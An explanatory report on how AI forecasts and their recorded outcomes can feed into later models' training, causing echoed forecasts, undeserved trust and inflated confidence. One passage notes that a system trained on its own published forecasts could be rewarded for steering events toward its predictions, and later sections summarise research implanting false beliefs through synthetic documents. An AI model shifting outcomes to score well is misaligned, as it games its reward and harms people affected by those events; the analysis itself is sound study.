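# AI models trained on earlier models' forecasts and their outcomes

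## AI forecasts, their outcomes and the models that come later

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now estimate the probability of events such as elections, bankruptcies and changes in oil prices. Companies and forecasting websites publish many of these forecasts and later record the outcomes beside them. Developers train new language models largely on text from the web, so an older model's forecasts and their outcomes can end up in a newer model's training data. The newer model may then learn to treat AI forecasts as trustworthy or reproduce the old probabilities, even when a forecast helped cause the event that seems to confirm it.

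Researchers have measured several steps of this loop separately, but no known experiment covers all of them together. Claims about the full loop are therefore derivations or guesses for now.

### One question from start to finish

In an invented example, an airline called Calder Air has ageing planes and a large loan to repay in the spring. In January, a forecasting site opens a question on whether Calder Air will file for bankruptcy by 31 March. A language model gives a probability of 80%, which the site publishes with a paragraph of reasons. A travel blog reports the forecast. Some passengers book with a rival, and the fuel supplier starts asking for cash in advance. On 9 March, the airline files for bankruptcy. The site's staff check the court record, mark the question "Yes" and leave the page online. Some months later, a developer gathers web pages to train its next model, including the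 Calder page, where the 80% forecast and the "Yes" appear a few lines apart.

The 80% is a *forecast*, a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. The "Yes" is the *resolution*, the answer the site records once the outcome is known. The model that gave the 80% is the *predecessor*, and the model whose training text includes the page is the *successor*. The two models can come from different companies.

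A successor can be trained on the Calder page at two stages. In pretraining, a model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to get better at predicting the next word. The Calder page gives it a little practice at predicting "Yes" after "AI forecast: 80%". In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of examples or graded answers to shape how it behaves, and may include forecasts picked because they came out right. The page doesn't show whether the passengers and the fuel supplier affected the outcome.

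Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus forecasting community and AI systems, along with the reasoning of systems from three companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Mantic generated its forecasts on 16 June, and Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, checked the status of every question on 19 August. The group keeps resolved questions visible "so the forecast record is complete". This is good practice for human readers, and it also makes the page unusually tidy training text. It is not known whether any developer has trained on it.

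### Track records and scores

A single "Yes" outcome does little to show that an 80% forecast was right, since an event with a 30% chance also happens fairly often. People usually judge a forecaster by a *track record*, a set of past forecasts from one source, each matched with its resolution. A track record shows good *calibration* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen.

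The *Brier score* summarizes the record in one number, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. The Calder forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the airline had survived, the score would have been 0.8² = 0.64. If a model gives each of ten airlines an 80% chance of filing and eight of them file, its score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. A model that answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

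Calibration alone is a weak test of forecasting skill. If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. The Brier score penalises this lack of discrimination.

Some recent results use the Brier Index, which is easier to read than the Brier score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that 100% on this scale is perfect foresight and 50% is equivalent to always forecasting a probability of 50%. The index is 100 times (1 minus the square root of the Brier score), so the score of 0.16 above becomes 60%.

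### When publication changes the outcome

These scores measure how well the forecasts matched what happened. Treating them as a measure of foresight assumes that events would have gone the same way without the forecasts. That is true of a storm, but an airline's creditors might read a forecast about the airline and act on it, changing the outcome.

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 with a parable in which depositors falsely believe that their bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) argues that the definition should also require at least some of the people involved to overlook their own part in the result and take the outcome as proof that the belief was true from the start. This matters for AI training because a later model that sees only the forecast "80%" and the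 outcome "Yes" has less evidence of whether the forecast affected the outcome than Merton's depositors, who could remember queuing to withdraw their money.

A *self-fulfilling forecast* is one whose publication makes the predicted event more likely, and a *self-defeating forecast* is one whose publication makes it less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a traffic example of the self-defeating kind, in which a service predicts a quiet road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. The paper traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954 by separating private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can. They showed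 that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps and the forecaster picks a number that accounts for the forecast's own effect. Such a forecast is correct, but it doesn't show what would have happened without a published forecast.

An event's *base probability* is the chance that it would have happened if nobody had published a forecast. Suppose Calder Air's base probability was 60%, and the lost bookings and the fuel supplier's demands raised the real chance to 80%. The page in the training text would look the same as it does now.

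### How good AI forecasts had become by late 2026

A model trained on a record full of misses would learn to ignore AI forecasts. This now matters in practice because AI forecasts have become good and cheap. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others took second and fifth place, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it. According to the same report, a forecast from human superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At that price, AI forecasts can quickly outnumber human ones on the web.

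The Cup is not a strict test, because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and its forecasts extend only four months ahead. Two weeks before the result, Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compared placings in such tournaments to exhibition results.

ForecastBench, a public test maintained by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions are about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so, as Epoch AI notes, a model can't have seen the answers in training. Once the questions resolve, they could become training text for the next model. In October 2025, FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected parity for late 2026. FRI's *AI models have likely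 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported likely parity in July 2026, earlier than projected. By then, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and Cassi's ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy. The superforecasters in the comparison last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate, which it lists as a caveat. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection more strongly and adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and with little updating, which is not how they normally work. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

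Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by comparing a team of ten Pro Forecasters it selects with a team of the ten best bots on new questions each season. In February, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI might pass the Pros only by mid-2027. The bot team's score against the Pros, where zero means equal performance, rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026, which Metaculus could not distinguish from zero over 99 questions. Most recently, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that the Pros led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). However, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

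On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems and very good human forecasters have become hard to tell apart in accuracy. Outside that range there is much less evidence. A 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, written after talks with FRI staff, describes two gaps. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one event happens, how likely is another?) than on ordinary ones, and nobody has yet had time to check AI forecasts that look decades ahead.

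### Undeserved trust, repetition and inflated confidence

Three separate things could go wrong when a successor trains on records like these.

A model trained on earlier models' forecasts and their outcomes could learn to trust AI forecasts more than their foresight justifies. It is reasonable to trust a source on one kind of question if it has been right on many questions of that kind. But some of the model's trust may rest on outcomes that the forecasts helped cause, which is called *self-referential credibility*. Even when forecasts don't influence events, the model can also extend its trust from the kinds of questions in the record to other kinds. This is likely to happen with questions about AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year; in the summer of 2026 they put only a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium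 Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. A later model that knows AI forecasters mainly from their tournament wins would have no reason to trust them less on these questions.

A model can also fail by repeating an earlier model's forecast without new evidence for it, which is a *forecast echo*. For example, a predecessor might give some event a 15% chance of happening before 2035, and a successor, asked two years later, might also answer about 15%, mostly because the figure was in its training text. Anyone who reads both forecasts will mistake them for two separate opinions.

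There is decent evidence that language models rely on numbers in their prompts. ForecastBench includes the current market price in many of its prompts, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, compares the benchmark's own baseline models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, close to coin-flipping, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots so that the bots could not copy them. But a price in the prompt is a far stronger cue than one figure in a vast training set, and none of these results shows how much forecasts in the training data would influence a model's own.

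AI forecasts can also reach later models through market prices, where they are harder to recognize. FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi wherever its AI's forecast implies that the price is wrong. To the extent that such bets move prices, a model that treats the market price as independent evidence is partly relying on another model's forecast.

Inflated confidence affects the successor's own probabilities, and it can arise even if the successor has no opinion about AI forecasters and no old forecast to repeat. In the Calder Air example, the base probability of failure was 60%, but the real chance after publication was 80%. Over many such cases, the published forecasts look perfectly calibrated and score 0.16. A successor may learn from them that airlines in this condition fail 80% of the time. Suppose a bank then asks it privately about one such borrower. Nobody else reads the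 reply, so no supplier is frightened by it and the chance of failure stays at 60%. An answer of 80% scores 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28 on average, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. An answer of 60% would have scored 0.24.

All of these failures can occur even when the model has no goal of influencing events. The model that gave Calder Air 80% may have been forecasting as accurately as it could. In another of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's examples, a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip. The platform displays the clip prominently because of that prediction, which makes the visitor more likely to click, so the prediction helps make itself true.

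The predecessor also gains nothing in its own training from what a successor learns. This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Training on the Calder page changes the successor's weights but not the predecessor's, so the predecessor is never rewarded when later models rely on its forecasts. If a developer instead keeps training one system on the resolutions of its own public forecasts, that system can lower its error by predicting better or by shifting events towards its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and ordinary training on the score would reward both. Even then, the reward depends on the outcomes and not on whether a successor relies on the forecasts.

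## How forecasts and outcomes get into training

A later model can learn three things from the Calder Air page. It can learn that the airline filed for bankruptcy in March. It can learn something about how to forecast, for instance that ageing planes and a large loan due in the spring are bad signs. It can also learn whom to believe, because an AI system gave bankruptcy an 80% chance and the airline then filed. Self-referential credibility comes only from learning whom to believe. Inflated confidence can also come from learning how to forecast, if publication raised the failure rates that the model learns.

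Training a model on what happened does not by itself make it a better forecaster. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, using models that forecast stock returns from past figures. They compared models trained only on data from before the forecast date with models also trained on later data. On the US market, the models with later data made larger errors in 18 of 20 comparisons. Training on worldwide data gave more mixed results. These models process numbers and can't recall news stories as language models can, so the finding applies only loosely here.

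What a successor learns depends on how the forecast and its outcome enter the training data. They can appear in the same document or in separate documents that the model has to connect. A developer can also deliberately train on forecasts selected by their outcomes.

### Forecast and outcome in one document

The Calder page is the simplest case. If many pages in the pretraining text have "AI forecast: 80%" near the top and about eight in ten of them end in "Yes", the model makes fewer errors by giving "Yes" about an 80% chance on such pages. It doesn't have to reason about forecasters, because whoever wrote the page has already matched the forecast with its outcome. If the pages name the AI systems, the model can also learn which ones forecast more accurately.

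The clearest public example is BTF-2, a set of 1,417 yes-or-no questions about events between October and December 2025. According to FutureSearch's *BTF-2 dataset release*, each row has a question, the rules for resolving it, about 12,000 characters of research, an AI agent's probability, the agent's written reasoning and the resolution. The average forecast was 29.2%, and 27.3% of the questions resolved "Yes". A model trained on these rows would therefore learn from forecasts that are about right on average. Anyone can download the set from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, and the announcement contains no limit on using it for training.

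The agent made these forecasts on a simulated date, using web pages that FutureSearch had saved earlier. The dataset came out after the questions had resolved, so its release cannot have influenced the outcomes. As training text, though, a row looks much like the Calder page, where publication did matter. To stop an agent from looking up answers during the test, FutureSearch uses a search tool that returns only pages from before a cutoff date, but a model trained on the dataset may have already learned them in training.

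*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger benchmark, which gives each AI model 1,000 questions every two weeks. Half are about single events and half are about pairs of events, for which the model must give a probability for each of the four possible combinations. When the answers come from a database, such as a list of share prices, the model makes forecasts for eight dates between one week and ten years ahead. This adds up to about 11,250 forecasts per model in each round. A collection of forecasts made by users of five forecasting platforms from 2015 to 2024 holds about 7.2 million. The benchmark's original 17 models would produce that many in about 17 months, although many of their forecasts are close variants of one another.

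The Forecasting Research Institute publishes these forecasts with the models' reasons and the resolutions. Its licence lets anyone copy and adapt the data, even commercially, if they credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms. The licence does not forbid training, though it is unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. The institute has little reason to keep old rounds out of training data, since it always tests models on new questions. A fixed set of past questions, however, stops working as a test once new models have trained on the answers, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*.

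Much of the ForecastBench data is still hard to use as a track record. The forecasts and resolutions are in separate files, so a raw copy doesn't show each forecast next to its outcome. At least 5,000 of the 11,250 forecasts in a round are for dates a year or more away, so their outcomes aren't available for a long time. Until a question from a prediction market resolves, the leaderboard scores the models against the crowd's latest forecast. A developer who used these early scores as labels would train a model to agree with other forecasters.

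In Metaculus's bot tournaments, AI systems compete on roughly 300 questions at a time. It is unclear whether Metaculus allows AI developers to train on the bots' forecasts. A successor model trained on them could misjudge which forecasters are reliable, for two reasons. Metaculus lets human competitors use AI tools if the final forecasts reflect their own decisions, so some forecasts under human names are partly the work of AI. Bots also usually rely on more than a single answer from one model. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's analyses, 86% of the winners in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. If the training data lists "GPT-5 bot" beside a good score, the successor may attribute to the language model accuracy that came partly from combining forecasts.

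A later model can also learn that AI forecasters are good directly from articles about the results. For example, an article might report that bots have matched professional forecasters without including any individual forecasts.

The date when a developer copies the web also affects how accurate forecasts look. As Halawi, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only if it happens. Calder Air filed on 9 March, three weeks before its deadline. A copy of the site made on 15 March would include the "Yes" for Calder, but the questions about airlines that survived would still be open. Forecasts of 80% would look more accurate in this copy than in one made in April. A developer could avoid this by waiting until every deadline in the set had passed.

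### Forecast and outcome in separate documents

Suppose the developer's copy of the web lacks the Calder question page but includes the travel blog's January post, which gives the 80% forecast, and a March newspaper story, which reports the bankruptcy without mentioning any forecast. Developers normally shuffle documents before pretraining, so the model may be trained on the newspaper story long before the blog post.

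It takes both documents to show whether the forecaster was right. The model has to match them to the same airline and the same period, and work out that the forecast came first. A blog post from April that says AI "gave Calder an 80% chance" could easily cause a mistake. It is unclear how reliably models make this kind of connection with forecasts, and they need it to learn which source to believe.

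A forecast echo only requires the model to remember the 80% from the blog post, whether or not it has read about the outcome. When forecasts and outcomes appear in separate documents, a model may therefore be more likely to repeat old forecasts than to learn how much to trust them.

News articles may also be missing from the training data. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Reuters and the Associated Press have blocked even Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers use. If news sites block crawlers and forecasting sites don't, training data will contain more forecasts without their outcomes.

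A developer can connect forecasts to their outcomes for the model. Chandak and colleagues used one language model to write forecasting questions and answers from about 248,000 news articles, and another to check them. Of about 745,000 initial questions, they kept 52,183. Checking was necessary because more than 40% of the questions chosen at one stage contained their own answers, and a model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. Their questions don't include earlier AI forecasts, but a developer could use similar tools to match old forecasts with later news.

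Records drawn from news and blogs are likely to leave out more misses than successes, because a striking success makes a better story. Suppose an AI system gives 80% to each of 100 events and 60 of them happen. If writers mention half of the successes and one in ten of the misses, the web will contain 30 successes and 4 misses, and the system will seem to have been right 88% of the time. The size of this effect for AI forecasts is unknown. A full list of forecasts, such as ForecastBench's, avoids this bias if all of it gets into the training data. A later model trained on both the list and the stories might still recall the stories better, because more pages repeat them.

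### Training on forecasts chosen by outcome

In fine-tuning, a developer can choose exactly which forecasts a model learns from. Halawi and colleagues did this in 2024, when language models were poor forecasters. Without access to news, the best of the 14 models they tested had a Brier score of 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd on forecasting platforms (lower is better). They gave two models, Claude-2.1 and a preview version of GPT-4, different sets of news articles and different instructions, and collected 73,632 forecasts along with the models' reasoning.

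One study kept a forecast only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd's and was within 15 percentage points of the crowd's probability. The study then trained the new model to answer with the average of the two probabilities. For example, suppose the crowd gives 70% and the event happens. The rule rejects a forecast of 60% because it scored worse than the crowd, and rejects 90% because it is more than 15 points away. It keeps 80%, and the new model is trained to answer 75%, along with the reasoning that led to the 80%.

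After this, 13,253 examples remained, 18% of the total. The researchers fine-tuned an older version of GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent, so it learned mostly from other models' forecasts. Adding the fine-tuned model to their forecasting system improved the system's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179.

The 15-point limit was included because choosing forecasts by outcome can make a model overconfident. A forecast above the crowd's can beat it only if the event happens, and one below can beat it only if the event doesn't. Every selected forecast therefore differs from the crowd's in the direction of the actual outcome, in some cases by luck. The limit reduces this problem but makes the new model depend on numbers that human forecasters had already published.

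Some of the winning forecasts may also have drawn on memorized outcomes. The training questions had all resolved before June 2023, and the models that answered them had been trained on text from part of that period. A model can write a convincing argument for a result it has memorized. The new model would then learn to imitate arguments written with hindsight. This would be little help in forecasting outcomes that are still unknown.

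Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, removed the human crowd from the process. They took 9,800 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had resolved between July and mid-December 2024. For each question, they gave a model a news summary and asked it for two separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. If the two probabilities were the same, they tried again up to four times, and dropped the question if the probabilities still matched. This left 9,427 pairs of reasoning chains.

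They then ranked the reasoning in each pair by the distance between its final probability and the outcome, |p − o|, where o is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". If the answer was "No", reasoning that ended in 4% ranked above reasoning that ended in 8%. Finally, they used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to write the preferred text in each pair and less likely to write the other, while limiting how much its writing changes.

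Turtel and colleagues trained two small models this way and tested them on 2,300 later questions. They also trained control versions on the same material with the rankings randomised. The controls saw the same news and the same reasoning, but the outcomes told them nothing about which forecast was better. The average Brier scores were:

| Model | Before training | Randomised control | Trained on outcomes |
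|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The abstract gives gains of 7–10% over both the original models and the controls, but by the scores in the table, Phi-4's gain over its control is about 6.5%. A third of Phi-4's total improvement also appeared in its control, which Turtel and colleagues think may have learned from the news articles. Still, both trained models beat their controls by more than chance would explain and did about as well as GPT-4o, a much larger model. This is good evidence that a model can learn to forecast from outcomes. The experiment did not test whether the models came to trust AI forecasters more.

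The ranking can favour overconfident forecasts. Suppose that events of a certain type happen 70% of the time, and a model answers 70% in one chain of reasoning and 90% in the other. The 90% is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so it ranks higher in seven cases out of ten. Training on these pairs therefore favours the 90%, although the 70% is correct and has the better average Brier score (0.21 against 0.25). Ranking by squared distance would not help, because it puts the two answers in the same order.

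The test results fit this pattern. After training, the share of DeepSeek-R1 14B's forecasts with a Brier score under 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, and the share with a very bad score (above 0.5) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Bolder forecasts helped on these questions but may not on harder ones.

Chandak and colleagues trained their model, OpenForecaster, without any earlier forecasts to imitate. OpenForecaster answers each question several times, each time giving a probability q that its answer is right. The training method scores each attempt against the outcome and makes attempts with above-average scores more likely in future. A correct answer scores 1 + (1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one scores −q², so an answer given with 70% confidence scores 1.91 if right and −0.49 if wrong. For any given answer, the model's average score is highest when it states the true chance that the answer is right. Unlike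 the ranked pairs, this reward therefore doesn't favour exaggeration.

The extra point for a correct answer encourages the model to guess. When Chandak and colleagues left it out, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, compared with 4% when they included it. When they rewarded only correct answers and ignored the stated probability, calibration became poor. With the full reward, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on 302 new questions.

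A model trained this way could still learn whose forecasts to trust. During training, OpenForecaster's prompts contained up to five passages from news published at least a month before the question resolved. If such passages often quoted AI forecasts and those forecasts were accurate, the model would get more reward by relying on them. Few news stories from 2023 to 2025 are likely to have quoted AI forecasts, so the effect was probably small in this case, but it would grow as newspapers quoted AI forecasts more often.

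### Private forecasts and public outcomes

The forecasts that Turtel and colleagues ranked could not have influenced the events, because the models produced them in private after the questions had resolved. The same is true of the forecasts OpenForecaster made during training. A model trained this way cannot raise its score by changing what happens.

The outcomes, however, come from a world in which other forecasts were public. Suppose a developer trains a new model on many cases like Calder Air, where published forecasts raised the chance of bankruptcy from 60% to 80%. The new model answers 60% in some attempts and 80% in others. Against these outcomes, an answer of 60% has an average Brier score of 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20, while an answer of 80% scores 0.16. Training will favour 80%, even though none of the new model's forecasts left the developer's computers. A control with randomised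 rankings, like the one Turtel and colleagues used, would not reveal the published forecasts' influence, since it shows only that the outcomes affected what the model learned.

How much a public forecast can affect the outcome depends on the question. Polymarket's odds were public while people were still betting on the events in Turtel and colleagues' data. One of their example questions was whether the tennis player Sebastian Korda would reach the quarter-finals of the Australian Open, and the odds could hardly have affected that. Another was whether the investment firm Pershing Square would sell shares to the public in 2024. Low odds might have discouraged investors and made the sale less likely, though there is no evidence that this happened.

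## How a model learns to trust a source

When a forecast and its outcome are in separate documents, a later model must connect the two to learn which sources to trust. Language models can do something like this in a simple laboratory setting, and it changes how they then learn from the same sources. The main experiment used invented names for famous people, and nobody has repeated it with forecasts.

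Here, a model "trusts" a source to the extent that, after training on the source's claims, it answers questions as though they were true. The model doesn't need to have an opinion about the source. For example, if a model trains on one new claim from an encyclopedia and one from a message board, it trusts the encyclopedia more if it then treats the encyclopedia's claim as true more often when answering questions.

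Ordinary next-word training could produce this. Other documents mostly agree with the encyclopedia, so a model that has stored the encyclopedia's statements in a usable form makes fewer errors on those documents. Storing the message board's statements in the same way helps little. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so after enough text, a new statement in the encyclopedia's style may affect the model's answers more than one in the message board's style. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) calls this *implicit meta-learning*, meaning that the model learns how to learn without anyone having designed the training to teach it that.

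### An experiment with invented names

Krasheninnikov and colleagues started with Pythia 2.8B, a public language model with 2.8 billion weights. They took 4,000 famous people from a database and gave each one an alias made of random letters. They wrote two kinds of short training text. A definition links an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". A question-and-answer pair uses only the alias, as in "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". Each person had six questions, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Definitions and questions were always in separate documents, so the model had to combine them to identify xyz as Cleopatra.

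The "qwerty" in the example is a tag that stands for the source of the definition. The researchers used two main tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might link abc to Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the UK. The strings had no meaning of their own, so any difference in how the model treated them came from this training.

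In the first stage of training, the model got definitions for 1,000 people with each tag, along with five of the six questions about each person. In the second stage, it got only definitions, for new people with new aliases. There were 320 people with the reliable tag and 320 with the unreliable one, and all of their definitions were correct. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. The second stage contained no questions, so the model could not reduce its errors there by treating the tags differently. Any difference in its answers between the two tags had to come from what it had learned in the first stage.

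The model did better on aliases that came with the reliable tag. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, each time with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people, and describe the differences as small but statistically significant. The gap was wider when they asked the model directly, "What is the name of xyz?"

The model's errors in predicting the wording of the definitions were almost identical for the two tags. The difference appeared only when it had to use a definition to answer a question. If forecasts work the same way, checking whether a successor can recite an old forecast would not show how much that forecast affects its own estimates.

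The second stage also included definitions with a tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked for names, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. When they mixed both stages into one round of training, the model did better with the reliable tag. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a source with a perfect record has more influence than one that is always wrong, but much weaker evidence that a perfect record has more influence than no record at all. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag, though that wouldn't explain why it did worse with the reliable tag than with the unknown one.

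### When the effect grows and when it disappears

No real source is right every time, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often the reliable tag was right, and made the other tag wrong just as often as the reliable one was right. At 50%, the tags carried no information and had no effect on the model. Above 50%, the difference between the two tags' effects grew as the reliable tag was right more often.

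At 95%, questions asking for names showed that the model had absorbed *wrong* definitions with the usually reliable tag better than *correct* definitions with the usually unreliable one. It did so even though it had trained on five answers about each person that contradicted the wrong definition. This is the most worrying result for forecasts, because it suggests that a source's good reputation can outweigh direct evidence that the source was wrong in a particular case.

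The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. That was partly because a model needs background knowledge to notice a contradiction, such as knowing that Socrates didn't live in the UK. The growth with size may reflect better general knowledge rather than closer attention to sources. The researchers also found the effect in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B. They count T5-3B, which has a different design, as another replication, but the results in their appendix leave room for doubt. The model's accuracy was falling in one version of the test, and they saw no effect in another version with questions about films and books. All of these models are very small by the standards of late 2026.

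The effect depended heavily on word order. It was clear when the person's name came last, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" or "xyz qwerty Cleopatra", and disappeared in all three orders that put the person before the alias. When the alias came first and the tag last ("xyz Cleopatra qwerty"), the effect disappeared when the researchers asked for names, but a weaker effect remained on the ordinary questions. This fits an earlier finding, known as the reversal curse, that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

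The wording of a forecast might matter for the same reason. The Calder Air page gives the question, then the label "AI forecast", then the 80%, which is one of the orders that worked in the experiment. A headline such as "AI sees 80% chance of Calder Air collapse" puts the number before the event, and the model learned nothing useful from that order. A much-discussed forecast would appear in both forms.

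The effect was just as strong when the researchers mixed all the text together instead of training in two stages, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. When they put each definition just before its question in the same document, the model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one. But it did so only when the definition was in its prompt, and the tags no longer changed how it learned from new definitions. A successor trained on pages like Calder's, where the forecast and the outcome appear together, might therefore learn to rely on AI forecasts in its prompt without absorbing new ones more deeply in later training.

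The researchers found a weak version of the effect in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and another version in a network that reads images of digits, so the effect doesn't depend on famous people or even on language. In the number puzzles, however, the definitions stopped making any difference once the model had enough practice questions about each alias. It could answer without them, so training didn't teach it which tag to rely on. By the same logic, a successor would learn little about forecasters from events it has plenty of other information about.

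### Why training might have this effect

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two main explanations and don't regard either as proven. The first concerns the gradient that the training program computes for each piece of text, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights to reduce the error on that text. If the gradients for "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and "What did xyz do? Queen" point in similar directions, a step that improves the model's prediction of the definition also improves its answer to the question. They propose that the first stage of training moves the weights to a point where the gradients for a definition and its questions are more similar when the definition has the reliable tag.

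To test this, the researchers compared the gradients for definitions and answers after the first stage, using data about people the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were indeed closer in direction when the definition had the reliable tag. The squared distance between them was the same or greater with the reliable tag, probably because the gradients were also larger with that tag.

Earlier theoretical work suggests that training in small random batches of text pushes a model towards weights at which gradients from different batches are similar, and that larger batches push it less. The effect did weaken as the researchers increased the batch size, and it almost vanished when they processed nearly the whole dataset at once. But the model also became worse at the task overall, so the result doesn't establish whether small batches explain the effect.

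The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways and learn to retrieve only the useful ones when it answers. If it recalled the source while answering, its internal activity should contain information about the tag. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find this information. With the standard word order, the classifier could not determine which tag had introduced an alias, or even whether the alias had been defined. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

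The model's trust in a source thus seems to take effect while the model is learning a claim. At least with the standard word order, the model is unlikely to be recalling the source afterwards and then deciding whether to believe the claim. If a successor learned from forecasts in this way, a predecessor's number could affect its answer with no trace of the number's source. Telling the successor later that the predecessor was unreliable might then do little good, because it could not identify which of its beliefs to revise.

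The tags may also simply have come to mean "true" and "false". To check this, the researchers skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model then did better on the "is" definitions when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. Trained tags had made a difference on attribute questions too, so in this one small model, a record of being right had an effect on those questions that the ordinary meaning of the words did not.

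### Repetition, warnings and reputation

Later work tested much larger bodies of text and found that models absorb repeated claims largely regardless of who makes them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on documents written by another model that all supported the same false claim. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when 350°F is normal.

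The trained models applied the claim as well as repeating it. They used the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven, and the claim affected their estimates of what a bakery spends on maintenance. They also defended the claim over four rounds of debate with a second model. Telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles weakened their belief only slightly. Belief in claims that contradict basic science was easier to weaken.

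Implanted claims took hold best when they were plausible and concerned recent events. One such claim was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, after the model's training data ended. Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. In a smaller Llama model, the classifiers could not distinguish any of the implanted claims about events after the cutoff from genuine knowledge, nor three of the five about earlier events. Forecasts are more like these claims than like claims about gravity, because they concern recent or future events and are meant to be plausible.

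Slocum and colleagues also tested directly whether a source's reputation matters. They had a model rewrite the documents to attribute the claims to well-known real people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The choice of source made no difference to how strongly the trained model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

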